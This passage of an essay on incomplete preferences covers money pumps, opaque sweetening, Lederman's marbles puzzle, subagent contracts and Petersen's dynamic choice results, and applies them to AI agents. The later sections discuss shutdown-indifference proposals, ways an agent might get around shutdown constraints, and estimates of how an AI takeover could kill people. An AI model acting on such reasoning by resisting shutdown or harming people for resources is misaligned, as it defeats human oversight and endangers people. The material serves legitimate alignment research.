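| Accept offer 3 and get B | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Refuse, with an even chance of A or B− | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The agent has a gap between accepting and refusing, so it may do either. It would prefer to accept only if the chance of ending up with B− were at least seven in eight. Gustafsson's principle requires it to accept however small that chance is. This would make sense if A and B were equally good, because even a slight risk of B− would then make refusing worse, but such a risk need not make refusing worse when there is a gap between A and B.

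Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and argues that preferences with gaps are defective if they could ever force a rational agent into a loss. Thornley asks whether capable AI agents will have complete preferences. They need not, as long as an agent with gaps can avoid the losses, whether or not rationality requires it to follow the policy that avoids them. Bales, who defines preferences by how an agent would choose, suspects that the exploitation argument for Completeness succeeds when the aim is to model AI behaviour, but does not develop the point.

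### Why cycles are worse than gaps

The argument against cyclic preferences is much stronger. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) present a money pump that works even on agents who look ahead. The dean example shows how such a pump works. The professor holds the full professorship and may swap it for one of three contracts, which the dean offers in turn: the same full professorship on slightly less pay, then the associate professorship, then the assistant professorship.

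If the professor refused the first two offers, they would accept the last, because they prefer the assistant professorship to the full professorship. Refusing the associate professorship would therefore leave them with the assistant professorship, which they like less, so they would accept the associate professorship. This means that refusing the first offer would leave them with the associate professorship. They prefer the full professorship to that, even on slightly less pay, so they accept the first offer and take a pay cut that they could have avoided by refusing all three.

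A strict preference settles each of these choices, so the argument doesn't need a principle of precaution. Thornley's policy doesn't help, because at the last offer it would require the professor to act against a preference. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money-pump arguments against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles. Besides precaution, the argument against gaps assumes that if a gap survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other. This assumption seems harmless in the solicitor's case, where the gap is tens of thousands of pounds wide.

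Anyone who accepts gaps loses one argument for Transitivity, an axiom that both the small-improvement test and Thornley's proof rely on. Gustafsson (2016) argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the standard money pump for Transitivity fails if rational preferences may have gaps, but succeeds if preferences must be complete but may be indeterminate, as defenders of the vagueness view could say. The pump against cycles works in either case, but it does not rule out preferring X to Y and Y to Z while having a gap between X and Z. A defender of gaps needs some other reason to reject that pattern.

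## Choosing when the outcomes are uncertain

Someone whose preferences have gaps can avoid losing out over a series of offers by remembering what they have turned down. Uncertainty is harder to deal with, because several principles for comparing gambles are compatible if preferences are complete but conflict if they have gaps. Someone with gaps therefore has to give up at least one of these principles.

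### Opaque sweetening

Suppose the graduate can't decide between law and the clarinet, and lets an agency toss a fair coin. The agency offers two schemes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scheme | Law on £80,000 (A) | Clarinet on £40,000 (B) |
| Sweetened scheme | Clarinet on £41,000 (B+) | Law on £81,000 (A+) |

As before, the graduate has a gap between each legal job and each clarinet job. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) introduced cases of this form, which philosophers call opaque sweetening.

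Both schemes offer an even chance of each career, and the sweetened scheme pays £1,000 more whichever career it delivers. According to Stochastic Dominance, the graduate should therefore prefer it. This principle takes each possible outcome and compares two gambles' chances of giving you something you like at least as much. If one gamble's chance is never lower, and is higher for at least one outcome, you should prefer that gamble. It makes no difference which outcome goes with heads and which with tails.

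Yet however the coin lands, the graduate does not prefer the sweetened scheme's job to the plain scheme's. On heads they get the clarinet on £41,000 instead of law on £80,000, and on tails they get law on £81,000 instead of the clarinet on £40,000. There is a gap between the jobs in both cases. According to Statewise Maximality, if there is no state of the world in which you prefer one gamble's outcome to the other's, you need not prefer that gamble. On this principle, the graduate may take either scheme.

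Hare's argument for the sweetened scheme, as Lederman presents it in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, adds a third scheme, which gives a law career paying £81,000 if the coin lands heads and a clarinet career paying £41,000 if it lands tails. The third scheme is better than the plain one however the coin lands. It differs from the sweetened scheme only in having heads and tails swapped, which shouldn't matter when the coin is fair.

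Hare called this approach Prospectism and its rival Deferentialism. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Limits of Kindness*, Deferentialism lets you adopt the attitude you would have if you knew all the facts. Suppose you would have no preference between saving one person in three hours and a different person in two and a half if you knew who was where. You may then have no preference even if you don't know.

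Hare cautiously sided with Prospectism. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Bader also argues for using Stochastic Dominance when some outcomes cannot be ranked. In 2014, Miriam Schoenfield argued that it is permissible to take either scheme, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Schoenfield objected that what we care about is achieving value, and that a chooser who is certain the sweetening will bring no improvement can't be required to take it.

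### Does it matter how the outcomes line up?

Francis and Gustafsson answer Schoenfield by looking at the considerations behind a gap. Suppose the graduate cares about money and music. The schemes are equally good for music, because each gives an even chance of a musical career. The plain scheme pays £39,000 more on heads, but the sweetened scheme pays £41,000 more on tails, so the sweetened scheme is better financially overall. The graduate therefore has a reason to take the sweetened scheme and no reason not to.

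Francis and Gustafsson also deny that we may always defer to our better-informed selves. Suppose a firm will pay the graduate a £1,000 bonus for correctly calling a coin toss. Once the graduate knows how the coin landed, they will prefer to have made one call rather than the other, but they should be indifferent beforehand. Deference therefore needs limits, and Francis and Gustafsson find no plausible limit that would still support Statewise Maximality.

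A stricter rule about states leads to a contradiction. Under this rule, you should prefer one gamble to another if you prefer its outcome in at least one state and don't prefer the other's outcome in any state. Francis and Gustafsson apply the rule to three gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
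| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

You should then prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, Gamble 2 to Gamble 3, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1. This is the same circle as in Hedden and Muñoz's example of three plans, with states in place of people. The rule is especially hard to believe here because all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes.

Statewise Maximality avoids the circle because it only permits a lack of preference. Doody (2019) takes an intermediate position in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. Doody defends Prospectism against the complaint that it can require an option that is certain not to be better, but argues that it faces a worse problem. According to Francis and Gustafsson, Doody holds that you *may* choose a gamble that is better in some state and worse in none, but denies that you must prefer it.

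Even this permission conflicts with Stochastic Dominance. If we replace B with B+ in Gamble 2, Gamble 2 offers better chances than Gamble 1, so Stochastic Dominance requires us to prefer it. But Gamble 1 is still better in state 1 and not worse in the others, so Doody's principle permits choosing Gamble 1. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Doody's reasons for permitting this choice would also be reasons to prefer Gamble 1, which would bring back the circle.

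They then argue directly against Statewise Maximality. We can adapt their argument to the graduate by adding unemployment, which is worse than either career in every respect.

1. The graduate should not mind whether they get law on heads and unemployment on tails, or the reverse. The same is true of the clarinet and unemployment.
2. By the Sure-Thing Principle, if two gambles have the same outcome in some state, we can ignore that state when comparing them.
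3. Take a gamble that gives law, the clarinet and unemployment in three equally likely states, in that order. Swap law with unemployment, then unemployment with the clarinet, then unemployment with law. The order is now clarinet, law, unemployment.
4. By steps 1 and 2, the graduate is indifferent to each swap. By Transitivity, they are indifferent between the original gamble and the final one.
5. Both gambles give unemployment in the third state, so we can ignore it. The graduate should therefore not mind whether they get law on heads and the clarinet on tails, or the reverse.
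6. So the plain scheme is exactly as good as its reverse, which gives the clarinet on £40,000 on heads and law on £80,000 on tails. The sweetened scheme is better than the reverse however the coin lands, so by Transitivity it is better than the plain scheme too.

The first step applies only to prizes that are easy to rank, so a supporter of Statewise Maximality cannot reject it merely by pointing to gaps. Giving up Transitivity would also stop the argument, but Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) argues that money pumps are a more serious problem for people who violate Transitivity than for those with gaps. The graduate should take the sweetened scheme.

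### Mira's marbles and matchsticks

Stochastic Dominance does not settle a puzzle that Lederman discovered. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks in very different ways, and has five of each. She would trade a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she has a preferential gap between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles.

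Someone now offers her a coin toss that Lederman calls the Hard Game. On heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. On tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, and she would prefer one more of each to what she has. Yet she doesn't prefer either of the two possible outcomes to what she has.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) formulates a principle that forbids the graduate to prefer the game. According to Negative Dominance, you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The two outcomes can occur in different states, so the principle is weaker than Statewise Maximality. It allows her to prefer the sweetened scheme, because law on £81,000 is better than law on £80,000.

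The principle is attractive. Mira has no preference among three options: keeping what she has, making the first swap, or making the second. It would be strange if she had to prefer a coin toss between the swaps to keeping what she has, when she doesn't enjoy tossing coins.

But other plausible assumptions imply that she must. Suppose Mira is neutral about risk and, at least for small numbers, values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last. She should then value a gamble that affects only one of the two goods at its average outcome. Lederman also assumes Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which of them she prefers. In the table, (4, −2) means a gain of four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles.

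| Roll of a four-sided die | Original prize | Improved prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks averages zero, so Mira is indifferent between this gamble and what she has. The same is true for four marbles.
2. The original die roll mixes these two gambles equally. By Independence, she is indifferent between it and what she has.
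3. The improved die roll adds four marbles on a 2 and four matchsticks on a 4, so she prefers it to what she has.
4. On a 2 or a 3, the improved die gives four marbles and costs two matchsticks on average. Mira values this pair of results at (−2, 4).
5. On a 1 or a 4, it gives four matchsticks and costs two marbles on average. She values this pair at (4, −2).
6. By Independence, the improved die roll is therefore worth the same to her as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

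Lederman proves more general results that do not require Mira to be neutral about risk or to value each extra marble equally. The conflict does require her to be undecided about swaps in both directions, but anyone who can be undecided about giving up marbles for matchsticks can presumably be undecided about the reverse. The puzzle arises for value as well as preference, since the two goods could also be achievement and happiness in a life.

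### Giving up Independence

Mira could keep Negative Dominance if she rejected Independence. Lederman shows that she could still have a fairly strong theory by following Stochastic Dominance and valuing a gamble at its average whenever she can rank all its prizes. She would then value a toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) at (1, 1), but would not have to value the Hard Game at its average, because she cannot rank its two prizes.

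It is hard to explain why Independence should fail. Mira would probably have to say that the improved die roll is not worth the same as the Hard Game, even though it combines two gambles that she values exactly as much as the game's two prizes. Those who reject Independence usually do so because it rules out some forms of caution about risk. But they typically think such caution is optional, while this solution requires even a risk-neutral person with gaps to violate Independence.

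Supporters of Statewise Maximality have to take this route, because their principle also permits Mira to refuse the Hard Game. Lederman shows that it commits them to more. Suppose Mira must choose between two coin tosses. One wins or loses her four matchsticks, and the other loses her two marbles on heads and wins her four on tails. On average, the marble toss gains her one marble and the matchstick toss gains her nothing. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, Mira plausibly does not prefer the marble toss's outcome, so Statewise Maximality permits her to take the matchstick toss.

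Deferentialism may even permit Mira to refuse a coin toss in which she gains a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails, with no effect on her marbles. She can apply a different exchange rate in each state. If the range of rates is wide enough, she can give matchsticks almost no weight on heads and almost all the weight on tails, so that losing one outweighs gaining a hundred.

### Requiring Completeness

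The puzzle does not arise if Mira has a single exchange rate between matchsticks and marbles. She then prefers (4, −2) to what she has if a matchstick is worth more than half a marble, and (−2, 4) if it is worth less than two marbles. Every rate meets at least one of these conditions, so she prefers at least one of the game's prizes to what she has.

Lederman considers this only weak evidence for Completeness. Whether one life is better than another depends on things like friendship and happiness, whereas comparing gambles also depends on how to treat risk. It may be hard to say which of two casino bets is worth more, but that casts no doubt on the value of the dollar bills. And if Mira knows that neither swap is better for her than what she has, it is hard to see what reason anyone could give her to form a preference.

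*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, gives a stronger argument that uses gambles affecting several people. For example, two graduates might each have our graduate's options, with their careers depending on the same coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate careers | First: law on £80,000; second: clarinet | First: clarinet; second: law on £80,000 |
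| Shared career | Both: law on £81,000 | Both: clarinet |

Both arrangements give each graduate an even chance of either career, but the shared career pays £1,000 more if it is law. The principle Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good therefore implies that the shared arrangement is better overall, because it improves each person's prospects. But if law and the clarinet are incommensurable, then two legal careers, or two musical ones, are presumably incommensurable with one of each. Every outcome of one arrangement is then incommensurable with every outcome of the other, so Negative Dominance implies that neither arrangement is better.

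This argument doesn't use Independence, so someone who gave up that principle to keep Negative Dominance must also give up Personal Good. A version of the argument also works if one of the two lives is replaced by never existing. This is a problem for views that avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion by treating some larger populations as incommensurable with smaller ones.

Requiring Completeness would resolve the conflict in these cases, but Tarsney and colleagues also describe a case in which Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict without any gaps. People come into existence in rounds of one, two, four and so on, and after each round there is a one-in-three chance that the process stops. Everyone in the last round has a bad life, worth −1, and everyone in earlier rounds has a good life, worth +1. Anyone who exists has a two-in-three chance of a good life. But the last round always contains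 one more person than all the earlier rounds combined, so the total is certain to be −1.

If we swap the good and bad lives, each person's chance of a good life falls to one in three, but the total is certain to be +1. Personal Good favours the gamble that is certain to have a negative total. If a higher total is better, Negative Dominance rules out that ranking. So at least one of the two principles must have exceptions in such infinite cases, even if all values are commensurable. This weakens the case for using them together to prove Completeness. In an early draft, the three authors reported that Spears rejected incommensurability, Lederman rejected Negative Dominance and Tarsney rejected Personal Good.

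### Giving up Negative Dominance

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance because of cases like this one. An employer offers you a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation and a coin toss that gives you either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed package is better on average for both pay and vacation. If you value each of them linearly, it seems sensible to prefer the fixed package, even if you don't prefer it to either package you might get from the toss. Negative Dominance forbids this because it depends only on how you rank whole outcomes, not on your reasons for ranking them that way.

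The set-of-utilities model offers a possible explanation for Mira's preference for the Hard Game. Suppose she gives matchsticks a weight w, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and marbles a weight of 1 − w.

| | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what she has | 0 | 0 |
| (4, −2) | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| (−2, 4) | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| The Hard Game | 1 | 1 |

At every weight, the game is better than what she has and so is at least one of its prizes, but neither prize is better at all weights. The game therefore satisfies a weaker principle that Tarsney and colleagues propose, under which one gamble is better than another only if every acceptable way of completing the ranking makes *some* outcome of the first better than *some* outcome of the second. The pair of outcomes can differ from one completion to another. This principle seems to capture most of what made Negative Dominance attractive.

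Mira's preference for the game fits the vagueness view especially well. On that view, it can be definite that one of the prizes is better than what she has, but indefinite which. Lederman finds the preference harder to explain if the prizes are truly incommensurable, because Mira then seems to care about a feature of the game as a whole that neither prize has. Francis and Gustafsson's appeal to considerations gives a reasonable answer, which is that she cares about marbles and matchsticks, and the game offers her more of both on average.

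Repeating the game strengthens the case for playing it. If Mira could play a hundred times and receive the net result at the end, she would finish with more of both goods as long as the coin landed heads between 34 and 66 times, which is about 99.9% likely. If she refused each game because she preferred neither prize, she would almost certainly miss a gain in everything she cares about. This makes Negative Dominance a poor rule for someone who takes many small risks, though it does not prove that Mira must play if there is only one game.

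Giving up Negative Dominance thus seems the least damaging solution, at least for a risk-neutral agent. If such an agent keeps Independence and Continuity, it behaves as if it had a range of exchange rates. It prefers a gamble to what it has if the average amounts of each good the gamble provides are an improvement at every rate in the range. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, a matchstick is worth between about 0.4 and 2.3 marbles. Mira would accept a gamble in which, on average, she gains three matchsticks and loses one marble, but would have a gap if she gained only two matchsticks.

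She would also have to refuse a toss between (−4, 2) and (2, −4), because she would lose one of each on average, even though she is undecided between each of these prizes and what she has. So we can't tell whether an agent will accept, refuse or remain undecided about a gamble just from knowing that it is undecided about every outcome.

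## Whether an agent gains by filling its own gaps

An agent with gaps can avoid losing money to other people, but it might still do better, by its own standards, if it turned its gaps into preferences. Three claims about gaps are easy to confuse. The first is that gaps are irrational, which Gustafsson tries to establish with money pumps. The second is that an agent with gaps misses gains it could have had. The third is that gaps won't last, because training or the agent's own reflection will remove them. A rational gap might still make an agent miss gains, and a gap that causes no such loss might still disappear.

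### A committee whose members can veto

Some agents won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth models such an agent as a committee that needs unanimous agreement. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. Both agree to move from plain cheese to either topping, but one of them vetoes any swap between the toppings.

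A committee like this can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each member corresponds to one function in a set of utilities. For the agent whose weight on people runs from 0.2 to 0.6, a member with a weight of 0.6 vetoes the swap from A = (10, 0), which helps people, to B = (0, 8), which advances the project. A member with a weight of 0.2 vetoes the swap back. The committee adds a rule that the agent keeps its current option when it faces a gap, so its choices depend on where it starts.

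Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Nobody can drain money from a market whose traders accept only deals that leave none of them worse off. But the market's response to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, so no single utility function over its total holdings describes it, and in 2019 Wentworth saw nothing wrong with that.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, disagreed. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023), he distinguishes avoiding sure losses from taking sure gains. Suppose one trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, while another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would be no worse off. Alice could then give Bob one of the peppers so that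 both gain. Soares expects intelligent agents that value resources to find deals like this, though they would also have to agree on how to divide the gain fairly.

### The contract

Soares persuaded Wentworth, who set out the argument with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, two people called John and David share a pizza.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
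|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they never swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects.

Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, which from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

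This contract could be bad for one of them if some offers are more common than others. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and will get one offer, which is pepperoni with a probability of 3/4 and anchovy otherwise.

| | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
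| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his veto; David does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |

If both give up their vetoes outright, David loses, because anchovy becomes half as likely. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up the veto with a probability of one in three, David's concession lowers the chance of anchovy by as much as John's raises it. The only overall change is that a one-in-eight chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni, which both prefer.

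The same trick works whenever an agent prefers X+ to X but has no preference between Y and either of them, which is the pattern used in the small-improvement test. The agent can adopt a preference for Y over X with one probability and a preference for X+ over Y with another. Raising the first probability makes Y more likely and raising the second makes it less likely, so some pair of probabilities keeps the chance of Y the same and shifts some of the chance of X to X+. Preferences without this pattern already fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has a reason to keep filling its gaps until none are left, which they summarize as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization".

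Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and admit several weaknesses. John and David are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. If they looked ahead while trading, they might accept a mushroom pizza they like less because many vegetarians will give them sausage for it. The value of each pizza would then change as time ran out, and the contract would have to specify a policy rather than just a ranking. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this odd mixture of foresight and short-sightedness could still arise if a designer, evolution or a training process shaped a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance.

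The argument also assumes that John and David expect the same offers. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though a bet or insurance between them might help.

### Are the gaps or the vetoes to blame?

Thornley replied that the loss comes from vetoing swaps one at a time, not from the gaps. Suppose a solicitor on £80,000 can join the orchestra and then move to a legal job on £81,000. Under the veto rule the solicitor stays put, because the orchestra is not better than their present job. Thornley instead proposes comparing whole series of swaps, rejecting any series if another leads to something you prefer, and choosing freely among the rest. Under this rule the solicitor must join the orchestra, because staying would leave them on £80,000 when they could have had £81,000. After that they may remain in the orchestra or take the better legal job, and they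 need no contract.

Wentworth answered that even a far-sighted agent seldom knows which offers are coming. But Thornley's rule can also take account of probabilities. Suppose the agent with weights from 0.2 to 0.6 has A = (10, 0). If it swaps A for B = (0, 8), it has an even chance of being offered A+ = (11, 0) in exchange for B, and it plans to accept. The first swap therefore gives it (5.5, 4) on average. At a weight of 0.2 this scores 4.3 against 2 for A, but at 0.6 it scores 4.9 against 6, so the agent may refuse. It would have to swap only if the chance of the second offer were at least about 82%.

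One commenter objected that refusing is still a mistake, because swapping leads either to A+, which is better than A, or to B, which is not worse than A. But this objection relies on the rule about states that leads to a circle in Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles, so an agent with gaps has good reason to reject the rule.

An agent too short-sighted to foresee the second offer will miss A+ without realising it, and so has no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer might want to change them, but as Thornley points out, that doesn't always help. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing A means missing A+, and the other half, choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. Giving the agent a firm preference between A and B therefore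 doesn't lower that chance, though giving it foresight would remove the problem.

The contract argument shows that an agent can end up worse off if it keeps what it has at every gap. Thornley seems right that the loss comes from this rule, which an agent that plans ahead doesn't have to follow.

### A rule that avoids sure losses

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves more general results about agents that never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. They follow a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which has two steps:

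1. Consider every plan you can still carry out, and discard any that is worse than another, along with any that is tied with a discarded plan.
2. Among the plans left, follow any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point.

The second step only chooses among plans that the first step permits, so the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. It also takes account of past and future options, so, as under Thornley's rules, the solicitor never ends up in a legal job worse than one they have turned down or could still reach.

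The theorems do not require full Transitivity, only Suzumura consistency. What the agent can avoid depends on how it looks ahead.

- If it does not look ahead at all, and no chance is involved, its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, though it may still drift into one.
- If it makes a new plan at every step, the rule keeps it from following a plan worse than another it could have followed. This also holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
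- If it uses backward induction, the same result holds even when those probabilities do depend on its plans. The first step of the rule is not enough here, because an agent that compares options only locally can miss a better plan.

In *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, listed on PhilPeople as forthcoming, Petersen works out the most permissive rule of this general kind for agents whose preferences are transitive but incomplete.

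These results are strong evidence against the claim that gaps must make an agent worse off, but they give less support to the claim that gaps are rational. Gustafsson would object to the second step, which depends on options the agent no longer has, just as he would object to Thornley's policy for the solicitor.

### Does the agent end up complete anyway?

Even if the rule prevents losses, an agent that follows it for long enough might come to behave as if it had no gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling, and gives different answers to the worry depending on what the agent can foresee.

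Petersen and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows what choices it may face. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred the hay. It had two acceptable plans and chose one arbitrarily.

Unforeseen choices are more difficult. Petersen proves that if they offer no new options, the agent's choice remains as free as before. New options can restrict it. For example, a solicitor who gave up an £81,000 salary for the orchestra and is then unexpectedly offered legal work at £80,000 has to refuse it, as if they preferred the orchestra.

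Petersen proves that this process has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent will then always be free to choose among the best options from each class, however many choices it has faced. With two classes, this means there is always at least one pair of options from which the agent can choose either.

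That guarantee covers only persistent gaps, which no improvement closes. The graduate can't rank law on £80,000 against the clarinet, but can rank law on £130,000 against both, so the gap is bounded. Legal jobs and clarinet jobs therefore don't form separate classes, and the theorem doesn't apply. For bounded gaps, Petersen has only the weaker result that the agent remains free to choose among options it can't rank if none of them is worse than anything else that has come up.

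In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". On this view, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had the complete preferences that go with it. To see the force of this, suppose our agent faces two choices in a row. In the first, it can give people 10 points or advance its project by 14. In the second, it can give people 10 points or advance its project by 3. Taken separately, each choice has a gap between its two options.

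| First choice | Second choice | Total for people and project | Weights on people for which this plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | (20, 0) | About 0.58 to 0.6 |
| Project | People | (10, 14) | About 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Project | Project | (0, 17) | 0.2 to about 0.23 |
| People | Project | (10, 3) | None |

An agent that settled each gap at random might choose people first and the project second. It would then get (10, 3) when it could have had (10, 14). Soares says a competent agent will not pass up a sure gain of this kind. An agent that plans ahead avoids this, but each plan it may follow is also the one that an agent with some single weight would choose, so someone who sees only the finished plan has no evidence of a gap.

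Petersen replies that preferences concern what the agent was willing to do, not only what it did. No single weight permits all three of the remaining plans, and if the agent faced the same choices again, it might follow a different one. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.4 would also give something up to get (10, 14) instead of (20, 0), while an agent with a gap between those two options need not. This difference is real, but it matters little to someone who cares mainly about what the agent does after it has chosen.

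Another commenter pointed out that, despite a gap between A and B, an agent that plans ahead has to leave A if the only route to A+ goes through B. This matters for the proposal to give AI agents a gap between being shut down early and late, because such an agent might pass through one condition to reach a better version of the other. Petersen answered that the rule permits the agent to stop at B as well as to go on to A+, and that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements to prevent interference with shutdown. But the commenter is right that the agent still has to move from A to B.

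### Would the gaps survive?

Some critics argue that a simpler agent without gaps can do anything that an agent with gaps can do. For example, we could take the agent with weights from 0.2 to 0.6 and fix its weight at 0.4. The new agent would choose only options that the original was permitted to choose, and it would not have to remember what it had turned down. This suggests that a training process that favours simple and capable agents would tend to produce complete preferences, though it doesn't show that gaps are irrational or cause losses.

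The strength of that tendency depends on what the process rewards. In the shutdown experiments, the researchers rewarded agents for choosing evenly between short and long runs, and the agents learned to do so. Without such a reward, the contract argument becomes more relevant, because training can take the place of the far-sighted designer. If an agent keeps missing gains because it sticks with its current option at every gap, training may fill the gaps. It may also teach the agent to plan ahead, which would let it stop missing those gains without filling the gaps.

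Not every system finds the deals that would benefit its parts. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth remarks that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start trading energy. Soares agrees that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses, but doubts that this is much evidence about advanced AI. They disagree partly about which systems matter. An agent that can examine and rewrite its own preferences may close gaps that would persist in an organ or a market.

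Agents normally have a reason to resist changes to their preferences. Someone who prefers A to B will not want to start choosing B, because that would be worse by their present preferences. Thornley concedes that agents have no such reason to resist filling their gaps. If our agent narrowed its weights to 0.4, none of its later choices would be worse by its original standards than the available alternatives. If it already plans ahead, the change would not improve its outcomes either, so even a small saving in memory or deliberation might be reason enough to make the change.

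Thornley mentions two possible ways to make gaps last. The first comes from Tim L. Williamson, who argues that filling a gap will often lead an agent to make other choices that look bad by its present preferences. This could happen if the agent filled its gaps one by one without checking that its preferences stayed consistent. For example, an agent that already prefers A+ to A might come to prefer A to B and B to A+, which would make its preferences cyclic. But an agent that narrows its range of weights avoids that problem. The second is to train the agent to value keeping its present pattern of preferences, including the gaps. It would then have a reason not to fill them, though Thornley would not want to rely on this.

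## Judging whether an AI could keep care for humans incommensurable with its goals

An AI trained on human writing may come to care a little about people while caring more about something else. If it reflects on its goals and combines them into one score, its care for people gets a small weight, and it will sacrifice them for a large enough gain. If that care were incommensurable with its other aims, no single weight would determine how large a gain justifies sacrificing people. To judge this proposal, we need to know whether such preferences are permissible, would last, and would protect anyone.

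### The dispute over a little kindness

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even an AI with no ill will towards people would kill them. It could use the energy stored in living things, and it would freeze the Earth if it enclosed the sun to collect its power. People who had built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might also build a rival. Soares adds that making an AI care about people even a tiny amount, in a way that survives reflection, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

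Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in the comments that this argument needs numbers. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone, since keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a tiny preference for human survival could then be enough for an AI to spare us. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would spend much more to protect the environment, or even to treat fictional characters well. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, mainly because of conflict.

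Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expected it to replace us with an improved copy. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI that wants "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including the first wish anyone makes for humanity's destruction. It might hold us to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would also distort its care, just as people who love nature might want to rid it of parasites. They conclude that having some humanlike values differs from having all our values at a low weight.

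In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. The motivation could come from its own preferences or from trade with others who care about us. Greenblatt estimates about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction.

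One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought the AI had at most a 10–15% chance of caring even a little about humans. The commenter imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 10 points for each star it gives to humans or 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would lose about eight billion points by killing everyone. It would give up the solar system to avoid that loss, but not the whole reachable universe.

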